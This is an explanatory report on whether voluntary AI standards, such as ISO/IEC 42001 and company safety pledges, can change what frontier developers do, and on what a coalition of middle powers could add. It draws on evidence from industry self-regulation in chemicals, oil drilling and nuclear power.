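# Can voluntary AI standards change what large developers do, and what could an alliance of middle powers add?

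## What are voluntary AI standards, and what is a middle power?

A voluntary AI standard describes how a company should build, test or manage artificial intelligence, and no law obliges the company to follow it. These standards range from short promises on a company's website to long technical documents that experts from dozens of countries negotiate line by line. Governments outside the United States and China have a particular interest in them, because nearly all the companies that train the most capable models are in those two countries, beyond the reach of other legislatures. A middle power here means a country or bloc that has economic or diplomatic weight but no such company. Some people argue that a dozen or so middle powers could influence the companies by agreeing on standards.

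People in the field call these companies frontier developers. The leading American ones are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, all based in California. China has dozens of leading developers, and the group changes more often, according to Gul's *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (2026). DeepSeek is the best known of them abroad. American companies produced 50 notable models in 2025 and Chinese companies 30, up from 15 the year before, as The Next Web (2026) reported from Stanford University's annual AI Index. The gap in performance is narrow, with Anthropic's best model leading by only 2.7% in March 2026, according to Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026). The gap in hardware is much wider. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put 72% of the computing power that AI chips have supplied since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China,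 which leaves less than a fifth for all other countries combined.

### Six instruments, in order of force

People in this debate use "standard" to mean anything from a press release to a clause in a statute. The table ranks the main instruments by legal force, weakest first.

| Instrument | Who writes it | Who checks it | What happens on a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company pledge | The company | The company, and any outsider who reads what it publishes | Public criticism; the company can rewrite the pledge |
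| Government-brokered commitment | Officials and companies together | Usually nobody with formal powers | Embarrassment before governments and the press |
| Technical standard | Experts in a standards body | The company's own internal auditors | The company corrects the fault or stops claiming to conform |
| Certification | A standards body writes the standard; a certifier applies it | An outside auditor | The certifier refuses, suspends or withdraws the certificate |
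| Code of practice backed by law | Experts or officials working under a statute | A regulator | The company must show that it meets the legal duty some other way, or face penalties |
| Binding rule | A legislature or regulator | A regulator and the courts | Fines, or an order to change or withdraw the product |

A company pledge is the weakest kind of voluntary standard because the company controls all of it. In 2023, Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions it will take as its models grow more capable. Anthropic wrote the policy, judges whether each model complies, and has revised the text several times.

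A government-brokered commitment adds a common text and a public list of signatories. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, the British and South Korean governments secured the Frontier AI Safety Commitments from sixteen companies, which promised among other things to publish frameworks for handling severe risks. A company that signs and then does nothing has broken no law. *Shaping the Future of AI* (2025), a summary by the British research programme K4DD of its work on international technology agreements, describes this lack of a built-in penalty as part of the appeal, because more parties will join and they can agree on a text and amend it faster than they could a treaty.

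The main technical standard for AI management is ISO/IEC 42001. Two non-governmental bodies published it together in December 2023: ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, and IEC, its counterpart for electrical technology. Both have national standards institutions as members. Their joint subcommittee on AI, SC 42, includes sixty countries with one vote each, according to K4DD. However, Kerry (2024), in *Small Yards, Big Tents*, explains that industry and other stakeholders usually lead the drafting, and that the main test of a finished standard is whether the market adopts it. A country that sends no experts can vote on a standard but has no part in writing it.

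ISO/IEC's standard *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2023) applies to organisations of any size that provide or use AI products or services. To conform, an organisation must adopt an AI policy and assign responsibility for it. It must assess the risks of its AI systems, decide how to treat those risks, and separately assess the systems' impact. It must then run internal audits, report the results to management and correct any shortcomings. One annex lists controls and another gives guidance on applying them. The clauses follow the same order as those in ISO's older standards for quality and information security, so a company that already uses those standards can add AI to its existing procedures.

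The standard is about management. It sets no level of dangerous capability at which a developer must stop and no safety test that a model must pass, and it lets each organisation choose its specific management processes. A frontier developer and a hospital with a scheduling tool can therefore both conform to it. This breadth makes the standard easy to adopt, but outsiders can learn little from conformity alone about whether a developer's latest model is safe, only that the developer has procedures.

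A company may declare that it conforms to a standard, or it may seek certification. In certification, a third party audits the company's management system and issues a certificate if satisfied, as Techopedia's *What is ISO/IEC 42001?* describes. Commercial firms such as BSI, Bureau Veritas and DNV issue the certificates, not ISO or IEC, and national accreditation bodies check these firms. The company chooses and pays its auditor, which creates the same conflict of interest as in financial auditing. Losing a certificate harms a company only to the extent that its customers care about certification.

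A code of practice has more legal backing. A statute imposes a general duty, and the code spells out one way to meet it, as the European Union's code for general-purpose models does. A company that declines to sign the code still has the duty and must satisfy the regulator in another way.

Developers must follow a binding rule, whereas they can choose whether to adopt a voluntary standard. California's Senate Bill 53, signed in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents. Sixteen months earlier in Seoul, companies had voluntarily promised to publish much the same kind of framework, so voluntary and binding measures can have similar content.

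### How a voluntary standard becomes compulsory

The ranking is based on legal form, which can be a poor guide to how much choice a company has in practice. A voluntary standard becomes compulsory for a company once someone with power over the company requires it to follow the standard.

A contract is the simplest way to make a voluntary standard binding. If a ministry's tender requires suppliers to hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, a supplier without one cannot win the work, and a supplier that loses its certificate midway is in breach of contract. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case in Japan. The government's 2026 procurement guideline for generative AI creates no legally enforceable duty, but it affects what suppliers do through sourcing and bidding. A Japanese expert told the researchers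 that companies take ministry guidance to mean "obey".

Regulators can get the same result through licences. In 2026 the central bank of the United Arab Emirates issued guidance that covers AI. The guidance is formally soft law, which means it creates no duty a court would enforce, but a bank that ignores it risks losing its licence. Schwab and colleagues account for this when they classify official documents. They treat a sentence with "should" in it as enforceable if the body that wrote it has enforcement powers, and as advice if it does not. However, a central bank supervises banks, so it has no power over a model developer in California unless the banks write the requirement into their contracts with that developer.

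Legislatures can go further and write a standard into law. Kerry notes that governments can adopt or adapt ISO and IEC standards, and the European Commission can ask European standards bodies to produce "harmonised standards" for this purpose. A company that follows a harmonised standard is legally presumed to meet the matching requirement.

Official endorsement does not by itself make a standard binding on companies. In March 2026 the European Committee for Standardization approved ISO/IEC 42001 without modification. According to the European edition of ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023), the standards bodies of 34 countries, including the United Kingdom and Switzerland, then had until September to make it a national standard and withdraw any conflicting ones. This obligation applied to the standards bodies, and companies in those countries could still ignore the standard unless a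 law, a regulator or a customer required them to follow it.

Courts are the least predictable route. In many legal systems, a judge in a negligence case can consider accepted industry standards when deciding what a careful company would have done. A developer may then have to explain why it departed from a standard it never agreed to.

### What counts as a middle power

Giovanni Botero, a sixteenth-century Italian diplomat, used the term "middle power" for states that ranked below the great powers but could stand without help from others. Australian and Canadian diplomats and academics revived it after the Second World War to claim a role for their countries in the United Nations. *The Middle Power Moment* (Patrick, 2026) recounts this history and finds that there is still no agreed definition, threshold or list of members.

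Part of the dispute is over which countries count as middle powers. Most of the G20 apart from the United States and China would qualify by measures such as population and national income, but Patrick expects several of those governments to resist the label. India sees itself as a future great power, while France and the United Kingdom are former great powers that still hold permanent seats on the UN Security Council. Scholars also disagree about how middle powers behave. An older Western tradition portrayed them as good international citizens, but Higgott (2026) considers that picture overstated from the start and now outdated. Higgott describes today's middle powers as pragmatic, hedging between the major powers issue by issue. If this is right, an alliance on AI would have to serve each member's interests rather than rely on its members' public spirit.

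Writers on AI use the term more narrowly, often for the most advanced economies outside the United States and China. Schwab and colleagues found that too restrictive because it leaves out Kenya and Nigeria, which are drafting some of the most demanding obligations for AI providers, and misses why Brazil and Chile matter. They define an AI middle power as a jurisdiction that hosts no frontier developer, and so cannot regulate at the point where a company creates a model, but whose market, regional influence or regulatory activity gives it leverage over how companies deploy models and what developers must demonstrate. For a question about leverage, this works better than a ranking by size because it groups countries by the handicap they share. The resulting group is very mixed, however. On the researchers' composite score of economic, diplomatic and other kinds of weight, France gets 8.15 and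 Kenya 3.42.

Applying the definition requires a threshold for frontier developers, and Schwab and colleagues borrow one from California's Senate Bill 53, which covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. A country hosts a frontier developer if a company headquartered there had trained such a model by 30 July 2026, according to published third-party estimates. France and Canada are the borderline cases. Mistral AI, in Paris, and Cohere, in Toronto, both train and release general-purpose models, but the estimates put both companies below the threshold.

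Mistral has since released a much larger model. Franzen (2026), in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*, reports that the company trained Mistral Large 4 over roughly two months on 4,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips. A rough calculation shows where that leaves France:

- Each chip can perform about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at a precision commonly used for training, and two months is about 5 million seconds. The whole cluster running flat out would therefore reach about 5 × 10²⁵ operations.
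- Large training runs often achieve something like 40% of the peak, although arithmetic at lower precision can double the speed. A plausible total is 2 to 4 × 10²⁵.

That is still below California's line, and three more weeks of training before the October 2026 release of the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) would not close the gap. But it is above the 10²⁵ operations at which EU law presumes that a model carries systemic risk. The model also trails the American leaders in quality. In Mistral's own published blind comparisons of code, graders preferred the answer from Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on 78% of prompts. France remains a middle power by this definition, though a single larger training run could change that.

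The United Kingdom also counts as a middle power, even though Google DeepMind has its head office in London. DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, Google's Californian parent company, and the classification holds only if one attributes a subsidiary's models to its parent. The British government probably has more legal power over DeepMind than Australia or Japan does, even if Alphabet makes the final decisions in California.

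Schwab and colleagues sample 20 jurisdictions, counting the European Union separately from France and Germany. This overlap matters little when mapping laws, because EU law applies directly in both countries. It matters more when counting the members of an alliance. If the EU is one of "a dozen countries", the alliance gains a market of 27 states, but France and Germany could not commit that market if they joined on their own.

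## Why do some people think a dozen mid-sized countries could influence AI developers?

Middle powers cannot regulate a frontier model at the point of its creation, but supporters of an alliance think they can still influence developers from outside, as customers and as governments whose approval is worth having. Their reasoning comes down to five premises:

1. Frontier developers want to sell in these countries, and they want the legitimacy that governments can confer.
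2. One middle power is too small to change what a developer does, but a dozen acting together are big enough.
3. A small group of countries can agree on a standard faster than the United Nations can.
4. Developers would rather meet one common standard than twelve different ones.
5. A developer that meets the standard for the group will apply it elsewhere too.

If all five premises are true, a dozen governments could, without passing a law, change how companies build and test models that people use all over the world. This would help only if the standard required something useful. All five premises could hold without improving anything if the countries quickly agreed on a standard that every developer already meets.

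### Who makes the argument

The idea has had support in industry as well as government. In 2025 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, called for a group of countries including the United Kingdom, France, Canada and Switzerland. By July 2026 he wanted the United States in charge. Semafor's *DeepMind’s Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026) describes the newer proposal, in which developers would share new models with a US-led standards body 30 days before launch, and the body could coordinate a slowdown if it found major risks.

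Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and a pioneer of the methods behind today's AI, said in Montreal in October 2025 that "Canada is too small by itself to have an influence," as Hemmadi (2025) reported in *Bengio says Canada can’t go it alone*. Bengio wants regulations that make companies disclose what their systems can do, what data they were trained on, what risks they pose and how the company handles those risks. Because regulators lack the expertise to assess the most advanced models, Bengio would also require developers to have independent auditors or insurers assess their products. An alliance that relied on voluntary standards would deliver only part of this, because Bengio is asking for binding duties.

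Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, gave the idea its largest audience in a speech at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026. The speech was mostly about trade, defence and the decline of the rules-based international order. In its only sentence on AI policy, Carney said that Canada was working with like-minded democracies so as not to be "forced to choose between hegemons and hyper-scalers" (Carney, 2026, *Davos 2026*). Hyperscalers are the companies that run the largest data centres. Carney did not propose a standard for AI developers. Advocates instead drew on his general account of bargaining. He argued that a country that negotiates alone with a great power does so from weakness, and that countries in that position end up competing "to be the most accommodating". If they combine, they can stop undercutting each other.

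Carney's method is "variable geometry", meaning a different coalition for each issue. *Carney's Variable Geometry Needs Constraints in the AI Age*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, objects that AI governance depends on regulatory capacity and on alliances that outlast the news cycle. The objection is fair, particularly for a standard, because someone has to keep revising it as models change.

By June 2026, Canada's national AI strategy included a proposal for a coalition of aligned democracies that would pool research, talent, computing power and procurement, according to *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns foreign AI platforms can be used against Canadians*, an Associated Press report carried by AM 920 The Answer. Of these, only procurement could give a voluntary standard force. In April, Britain's technology secretary, Liz Kendall, had said her country would work with France, Germany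 and Canada on AI security (Reuters, *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*, 2026).

That same June, leaders of government-linked AI policy organisations met at the British High Commission in Ottawa to discuss the second International AI Safety Report, an expert review that Bengio oversees. BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* reports the discussion under a rule that barred journalists from naming speakers. Participants thought that middle powers could create an influential new authority over AI companies, separate from the United States and China. One policy adviser said that if Carney called for a pause in AI development, "nothing would happen", and that Canada needed a coalition to gain enough bargaining power. The adviser also complained that the Davos speech had led to little meaningful follow-up.

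An advocate at the meeting, just back from California, said that a number of people working on frontier models wanted middle powers "to step up to the plate" because they did not trust the US government to act in good faith. If many staff feel this way, an alliance would have supporters inside the companies. But this is one anonymous person's account of private conversations, and employees do not set company policy. At the G7 summit in France that week, the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind instead called for a coalition led by the United States, and Carney reportedly agreed that the US could lead one.

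### What would refute each premise

Evidence could show any of the five premises to be false. There is already evidence on what companies want and how fast groups of countries reach agreement. The claims that a dozen countries would be big enough, and that developers would apply the standard elsewhere, are predictions about an alliance that does not yet exist.

The evidence so far suggests that large markets matter to AI developers, though a developer pulling out of several of them to avoid their rules would cast doubt on this. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) accepts that access to the European market has changed how large US technology companies behave, although it criticises Europe for relying too much on regulation. Companies also seem to value official approval. At the G7 summit they proposed sharing oversight duties with governments through a common framework for setting standards,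 according to Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026). The offer suggests that they want legitimacy, although they may also have hoped to write the rules themselves.

However, a company that wants access to a foreign market can ask the US government to oppose that market's rules instead of accepting them. The Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives' *Will Canada govern AI for the public good* cites a count of 260 complaints that ten American technology lobby groups filed with US trade negotiators. These complaints show that the companies care about foreign markets and have a cheaper option than complying with the rules.

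The premise about size would fail if the combined market was still too small to justify the cost of compliance. Anton Leicht, a prominent sceptic, thinks that regulation by middle powers only ever had a marginal effect on frontier development. It would also fail if members made separate deals, because the alliance would lose their combined influence. The US government has already considered pressuring such groups. Brookings describes a draft State Department letter, which Reuters reported in August 2026, about Pax Silica, a US-led AI supply chain initiative whose signatories include Japan, South Korea and the European Union. The draft says governments cannot combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with those of the United States. Its immediate target was a Chinese-led organisation, but the wording could also cover a middle-power alliance. Reuters could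 not establish whether the department would send the letter.

The main evidence that small groups can act faster comes from regional bodies. *The quiet regionalisation of AI governance*, an article from Australia's Lowy Institute that Huxiu (2026) published in Chinese, argues that bodies such as the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) move faster than global forums because they have fewer members and those members' positions are more similar. ASEAN is adding AI provisions to a digital trade agreement, while global talks have produced only non-binding communiqués. But a country that breaks a trade agreement can lose trade benefits, so this example does not show that small groups write good voluntary standards.

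Small groups can also be slow. The EU's AI Act entered into force more than three years after the European Commission proposed it in April 2021. If a dozen countries took that long over a voluntary text, they would lose speed, the main advantage of staying small. Agreeing to cooperate is the quick part. Norway's prime minister said that Carney had joined a plan for a new AI framework by text message within ten minutes (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026, *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls*). Officials would need far longer to settle which test results should stop a developer from releasing a model.

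Companies say they want common standards. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked the G7 leaders for "globally accepted standards for testing", according to a CNBC report that The Greek Courier (2026) reposted. The preference probably has limits. Following loose guidance from twelve countries may cost a developer less than meeting one joint standard that requires months of outside testing, in which case the developer would prefer the separate guidance. A company could also want a single standard written by someone other than the middle powers. PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026) reports that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all asked for American leadership. The premise that companies want common standards would be false if they lobbied against joint standards in general, and so far they have not. But wanting a common standard gives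 them no particular reason to choose one from middle powers.

The hope that developers would apply the standard elsewhere draws on the Brussels effect, in which EU rules spread abroad because companies find it cheaper to follow one rule everywhere. Schwab and colleagues summarise the dispute over whether this works for AI. To comply with the EU's data-protection law, companies rebuilt the systems that store and process personal data, after which running a weaker version for other countries made no economic sense. By contrast, an AI company can sell the same model everywhere and vary only the accompanying documents. This approach, called divisible compliance, is cheap because the company has already paid for the model, which is the expensive part. But some researchers point out that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself, and that customising a model for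 each market would be costly.

Both sides can be right, depending on what the standard requires. If it requires a developer to file a confidential risk assessment with officials in Tokyo and Ottawa, a user in Lagos gains nothing. But if it requires independent testing before release, and the developer retrains the model to fix a fault the testers find, the user in Lagos gets the corrected model too. Proof that developers routinely switch off safeguards outside the countries that demand them would refute the premise that these benefits spread. The alliance could then still protect people in its member countries, but it could no longer claim to influence AI worldwide.

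### How many countries?

"A dozen" seems to have been chosen for convenience rather than calculated. Carney gave no number at Davos. The closest thing to a list is in Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, a 2026 call for proposals worth about $10 million, with Bengio and Leicht among its advisers. It names the UK, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Switzerland, Canada, Australia, Japan, South Korea and Singapore, plus blocs like the EU, and says the list is not fixed. The foundation chose these countries for their positions in the chip and robotics supply chains, capital and market power, diplomatic reach, capable governments and skilled people. The Centre for Future Generations' *AI preparedness robust policy options for Europe* names only the UK, Canada, Japan, South Korea and India as partners for the EU.

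*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) considers how government institutes that study and test AI could help write safety standards. It evaluates three groups of countries: the signatories of the Seoul Declaration, a May 2024 statement on AI safety; those signatories plus China; and a group open to all countries. The Seoul signatories were ten countries and the EU, which is close to a dozen, but they included the United States, which has legal authority over most of the leading developers and would not be part of a middle-power alliance.

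Each new member adds customers and procurement budgets, which makes the group harder for a developer to ignore. But if the largest economies join first, each later member adds less weight than the one before, while still bringing another government that can object. The number of pairs of countries that might disagree also grows faster than the membership, from 66 pairs among 12 countries to 210 among 21. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that 21 countries joined the European Commission in a September 2026 call for mandatory testing.

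Disagreement among members also weakens the text. Suppose eleven members want outside experts to test every frontier model before release, but the twelfth, which hopes a developer will build a data centre there, wants companies to test their own. If the group works by consensus, it will probably settle on a phrase like "independent testing where appropriate", which a developer can interpret as it likes. Voting would let the majority overrule the objection, but a country that loses the vote can decline to use a voluntary standard.

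The EU has the largest market of any likely member, but its own states disagree. France at first opposed joining Pax Silica, for example, and the EU signed only in late June 2026. Chatham House, a London think tank, suggests in a February 2026 paper that smaller groups such as the Nordic or Gulf states may coordinate more easily than a large and diverse bloc. Global Partners Digital's *The AI Governance Void* (2026) similarly criticizes that month's AI summit in India for covering so many topics that it was hard to build a coalition around any of them.

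A group can also be too small, or its members too alike, to have much legitimacy. Eleven states from outside the Council of Europe helped negotiate its 2024 treaty on AI, but Schwab and colleagues note that none was from Africa, South Asia or Southeast Asia. An alliance of ten rich countries would face the same criticism if it claimed to set a standard for the world. If membership were limited to democracies, as Carney's wording implies, governments would first have to agree on which countries qualify. The Lowy article gives Turkey and India as examples of countries whose status would be disputed. One compromise is for a small core to write the standard and let others adopt it later, although the latecomers would have no say in the text.

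### Building a shared model, or siding with a superpower

Governments considering an alliance on standards are also hearing two other proposals. One is to build a frontier model together. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), co-authored by Bengio, makes the fullest case for it. It argues that a country without its own frontier model either relies on American or Chinese systems, and risks the supplier cutting off service or imposing worse terms, or avoids them and lets its economy and armed forces fall behind. A jointly owned model would remove this dilemma, because no foreign government could withdraw it.

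The economic case rests on the difference between training a model and running it. A companion article, *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, compares training a model to writing a book and running it to printing copies. Training costs the same however many people use the model, so countries save money by training one together, and each can then run its own copy. The article estimates that training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, perhaps rising to several billion within a few years.

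A group of rich countries could afford to build a shared AI model once, but keeping up would be much harder. Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge that it would probably take significantly more investment. Brookings expects five American companies to spend more than $700 billion on infrastructure in 2026, while the EU and its member states are offering up to €10 billion towards new AI computing centres. The blueprint's figures on talent are also generous. It counts 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers as having ties to countries outside the United States and China, but this includes anyone who comes from such a country and now works in California. A shared model also wouldn't directly make American or Chinese models safer, which is the purpose of a standard.

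The other proposal is to align with a superpower, usually the United States, mainly for access. Chatham House explains that an aligned country gets the most advanced technology quickly, without paying to develop it, and may also get security guarantees. Its leading example is the United Arab Emirates, which offered capital and energy and in return became the first international partner in Stargate, the American data-centre project. However, a junior partner may have to accept the superpower's standards even where they conflict with its own preferences. A government that has agreed to this would find it difficult to join an alliance whose purpose is to set different standards.

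Events in June 2026 weakened the case for alignment. Anthropic had just extended access to Mythos, then its most advanced model, to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries. Less than two weeks later, the US government ordered it to cut off all foreign access (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, 2026). Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for everyone, including Americans. It then negotiated the release for two and a half weeks with no established procedure, according to Axios (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). The US government later lifted the restrictions, but its partners had learned that it could impose them without warning. An alliance on standards would not have protected them either, because Anthropic had to obey the order.

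## When do companies follow standards that no law requires?

If a group of middle powers published a voluntary standard, each developer would decide for itself whether following it was worthwhile. An inequality sets out what goes into that decision. A company complies when:

C < B + q·s·M + Δp·K

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| C | The added cost of complying, beyond what the company would have spent anyway |
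| B | The gain from complying, in customers, insurance, reputation and staff |
| q | The chance that the company loses a market if it does not comply |
| s | The share of the company's profit that comes from that market |
| M | The company's total profit |
| Δp | How far compliance lowers the chance of a costly law |
| K | What that law would cost the company |

B is what the company gains even without any government threat. q·s·M is the profit it can expect to lose by being shut out of a market, so it depends on how much business an alliance's members bring. Δp·K is the value of preventing a law, which is small unless the company thinks legislators might pass one.

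C includes only added costs, so it is close to zero for a standard the developer already meets. A standard that changes what the developer does could be expensive, and for a frontier developer the main expense may be delay. If a company has to share a model with outside testers 30 days before launch, as Demis Hassabis has proposed, it loses a month of sales and may lose some customers to a rival that launches first.

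Companies do not calculate this neatly. Executives may comply out of conviction, or because their competitors have. But the inequality shows what an alliance could try to change. For example, if twelve governments accepted the same test results, C would fall because the developer would pay for the tests only once.

### Where the gain comes from

The most direct reason for a company to follow a voluntary standard is that a customer insists on it. Potoski and Prakash (2005), in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, give the example of Ford, which has required its suppliers to obtain certification to ISO 14001, a standard for environmental management. Setting up the management system and paying for an audit cost between $25,000 and more than $100,000 per facility. A parts maker with ten factories might therefore spend between $250,000 and more than $1 million, which is probably much less than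 it would lose if Ford stopped buying from it. A government could likewise require the companies that sell it AI services to follow a standard.

Consumers seem to matter less. Potoski and Prakash interviewed managers at three certified plants, and only one thought certification sent a message to car buyers. But all nine government regulators they interviewed took it as a sign of some commitment to the environment. One called it the "gold standard", though he added that few regulators would approve a certified plant without checking it.

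Insurance can give companies a financial reason to follow safety standards. American reactor operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, to inspect one another's plants. According to INPO's chapter in the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026), members have authorised it to send its evaluations to the industry's mutual insurer, and the results affect what each member pays. This works because the insurer sees the inspection results and because federal rules require reactor owners to carry insurance, so they cannot avoid a higher premium by going without. An insurer that knew only what AI developers published would struggle to charge careless developers more than careful ones.

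Liability law gives companies another reason to comply. A court may treat compliance with an accepted standard as evidence of reasonable care, which gives the company a partial defence against a negligence claim. The defence is only partial because a whole industry can be careless. In a 1932 American case, the owners of two tugboats argued that few tugs carried radios to receive storm warnings, but the court still held them liable.

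Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes making the defence much stronger. Governments would authorise private bodies to certify frontier developers that volunteered. A certified developer would be protected from tort claims over its customers' misuse of its models. (A tort is a wrong for which the victim can sue.) This protection could make B exceed C without any threat. However, people harmed by that misuse would lose a possible source of compensation, so the plan would benefit the public only if certification prevented enough harm. The plan also needs a statute. A middle power could pass one, but it would protect a developer only from claims under that country's law.

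Investors and staff can also add to B. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) noted that by 2000 some managers of socially responsible funds were rewarding companies that adopted their trade association's standards. Potoski and Prakash describe farms in Iowa that formed a certified cooperative in the hope of attracting investment in biotechnology. Frontier developers also compete for a small number of researchers, some of whom care about safety. But investors and staff can also discourage companies from following standards, since many hold shares that gain value when the company releases products quickly.

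### Why joining is not the same as improving

A company can collect most of these benefits by appearing to comply. Suppose compliance brings a company $20 million in benefits and costs $10 million, while a convincing imitation costs $1 million. If nobody can tell the difference, compliance earns $10 million and imitation earns $19 million. Now suppose an auditor catches some imitators, who lose the benefits but face no other penalty. Compliance then earns more on average only if the chance of being caught exceeds 45%. An additional penalty of $10 million lowers that threshold to 30%. Inspections and penalties can therefore partly substitute for each other, but a penalty is useless if nobody detects breaches.

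Imitation is one reason a long list of signatories proves little. Another is that companies choose whether to join. If the safest factories in an industry sign up to a standard, members will have fewer accidents than non-members even if the standard has no effect. The opposite bias is also possible, because a company with a bad record has the most to gain from a respectable label. If the worst performers join, a standard that works could look ineffective.

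To separate the effect of a standard from the effect of who joins, researchers need to know how members performed before joining and how similar non-members changed over the same period. Even then, an unmeasured factor, such as a new chief executive who cares about safety, could lead a company both to join and to improve.

### Chemicals and oil: standards without outside checks

The American chemical industry created its Responsible Care programme in 1989, five years after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. Most people did not distinguish between chemical companies, so one careless company could damage all the others. Nash compared the environmental codes of American trade associations and found that they have emerged only in industries that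 the public and government distrust or consider inherently unsafe.

The Chemical Manufacturers Association required all its members to adopt the programme's more than 100 management practices, but companies set their own targets. The pollution code called for continuing reductions without specifying an amount, so a company could have met it by using less office paper. Each company assessed itself once a year and sent in a report signed by its chief executive. A board member described the association's approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association never expelled a company for falling short.

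King and Lenox tested whether the programme reduced pollution, using data from 1987 to 1996 on 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies. Of these companies, 130 were members in 1990 and 160 by 1996. The researchers added up each facility's reported emissions of 246 chemicals, weighted by toxicity, and compared the total with what they would expect from a facility of that size in that line of business. They then compared how quickly members and non-members improved.

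Members polluted more than their peers at the start, which fits the idea that companies with bad records value the label most. They then improved more slowly than non-members. When King and Lenox adjusted for fixed differences between companies, the gap in improvement was no longer statistically significant, but that test is weak because it relies on the few companies that joined or left after 1990. The results suggest that the programme did not make its members improve faster, and the evidence that it made them worse is uncertain. Members may also have reported their emissions more fully than other companies, which would have made them look dirtier.

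Toxicity-weighted emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the decade. After 1990, non-members cut their emissions faster than before, while members continued at about their earlier pace. Without this comparison, the association could have pointed to the industry-wide fall as evidence that its programme worked. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have done more to improve non-members' performance, by turning public attention towards them.

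A further problem in the oil industry was that its main lobbyist, the American Petroleum Institute (API), also wrote its safety standards for offshore drilling. The US Interior Department adopted many of these standards as regulations. After the *Deepwater Horizon* rig exploded in 2010, the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling concluded in *Changing Business as Usual* (2011) that API's double role had compromised the standards. An industry representative told the commission that they had come to express the "lowest common denominator", a level almost every operator could already reach. The industry had thus kept C in the inequality close to zero.

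From 2004 to 2009, deaths per hour worked offshore were more than four times as high in US waters as in European ones, although many of the same companies operated in both. This suggests that the same company will behave differently depending on what the authorities in each place expect. The comparison does not isolate the effect of API's standards, because Europe also had different regulators and a different safety culture.

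### What an outside audit adds

ISO 14001 resembles Responsible Care in many ways. It is also a standard for management, and it sets no limit on pollution. It has no obvious way to punish a member that falls short. The main difference is that most companies that adopt it pay an outside auditor, who returns every year. (A company may also audit itself and declare that it conforms, but ISO discourages this.)

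Potoski and Prakash studied 3,709 American facilities covered by federal clean-air law, of which 151 had a certificate by December 2001. They measured the share of months in 2000 and 2001 in which regulators listed each facility as breaking air-pollution rules. To adjust for selection, they modelled which facilities would join, using their size, emissions, inspections and past violations, before estimating the effect of certification. They found that certification reduced the share of time a facility spent out of compliance by about 7 percentage points, or 25 days a year.

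Most of that estimate comes from the adjustment. The reported averages are much closer. Certified facilities were out of compliance 11.4% of the time and the others 12.5%, a difference of about four days a year. If the estimate and these averages are both right, the certified facilities would have been out of compliance about 18% of the time without their certificates, well above the average. This is plausible, because facilities with middling records were more likely to join than those with perfect or terrible ones. The result also held up in other statistical models. But the sample contained only 151 certified facilities, and some may have got their certificates late in the two years under study, so the evidence is stronger for the direction of the effect than for its size.

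In *The Voluntary Environmentalists*, their 2006 book on the same standard, Prakash and Potoski report that certified companies also pollute less on average. They think ISO 14001 did better than Responsible Care because it required outside audits, and the regulators and managers they interviewed often said that audits discouraged shirking. But no one has tested this explanation directly. The two programmes also differed in reputation and in which companies joined, and the two studies measured different outcomes.

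This is the most relevant evidence for ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard, because it has the same kind of requirements and auditors. It gives some reason to expect certified AI companies to break fewer rules. But Potoski and Prakash measured compliance with detailed air-pollution laws that already existed, and they do not claim that certification would work if those laws were weaker. Many countries have few binding rules for frontier developers, so better management there might simply help a company pursue its own goals more efficiently.

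### Penalties that companies accept

INPO goes much further than an annual audit. Its 22 members include every organisation licensed to run a commercial reactor in the United States. Teams that include staff from other operators inspect each plant and give it a numerical rating, and chief executives hear the results in person. If a member does not respond, INPO can go to the company's board of directors and eventually suspend its membership. In its first 15 years, INPO persuaded some companies to shut plants or delay opening them until they had dealt with specific safety problems, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*.

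The performance of American reactors has improved greatly since then. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) reports that they ran about 60% of the time a year after Three Mile Island and more than 90% of the time by 2010. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) describes 1998 research from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that modelled INPO's effects and found fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output.

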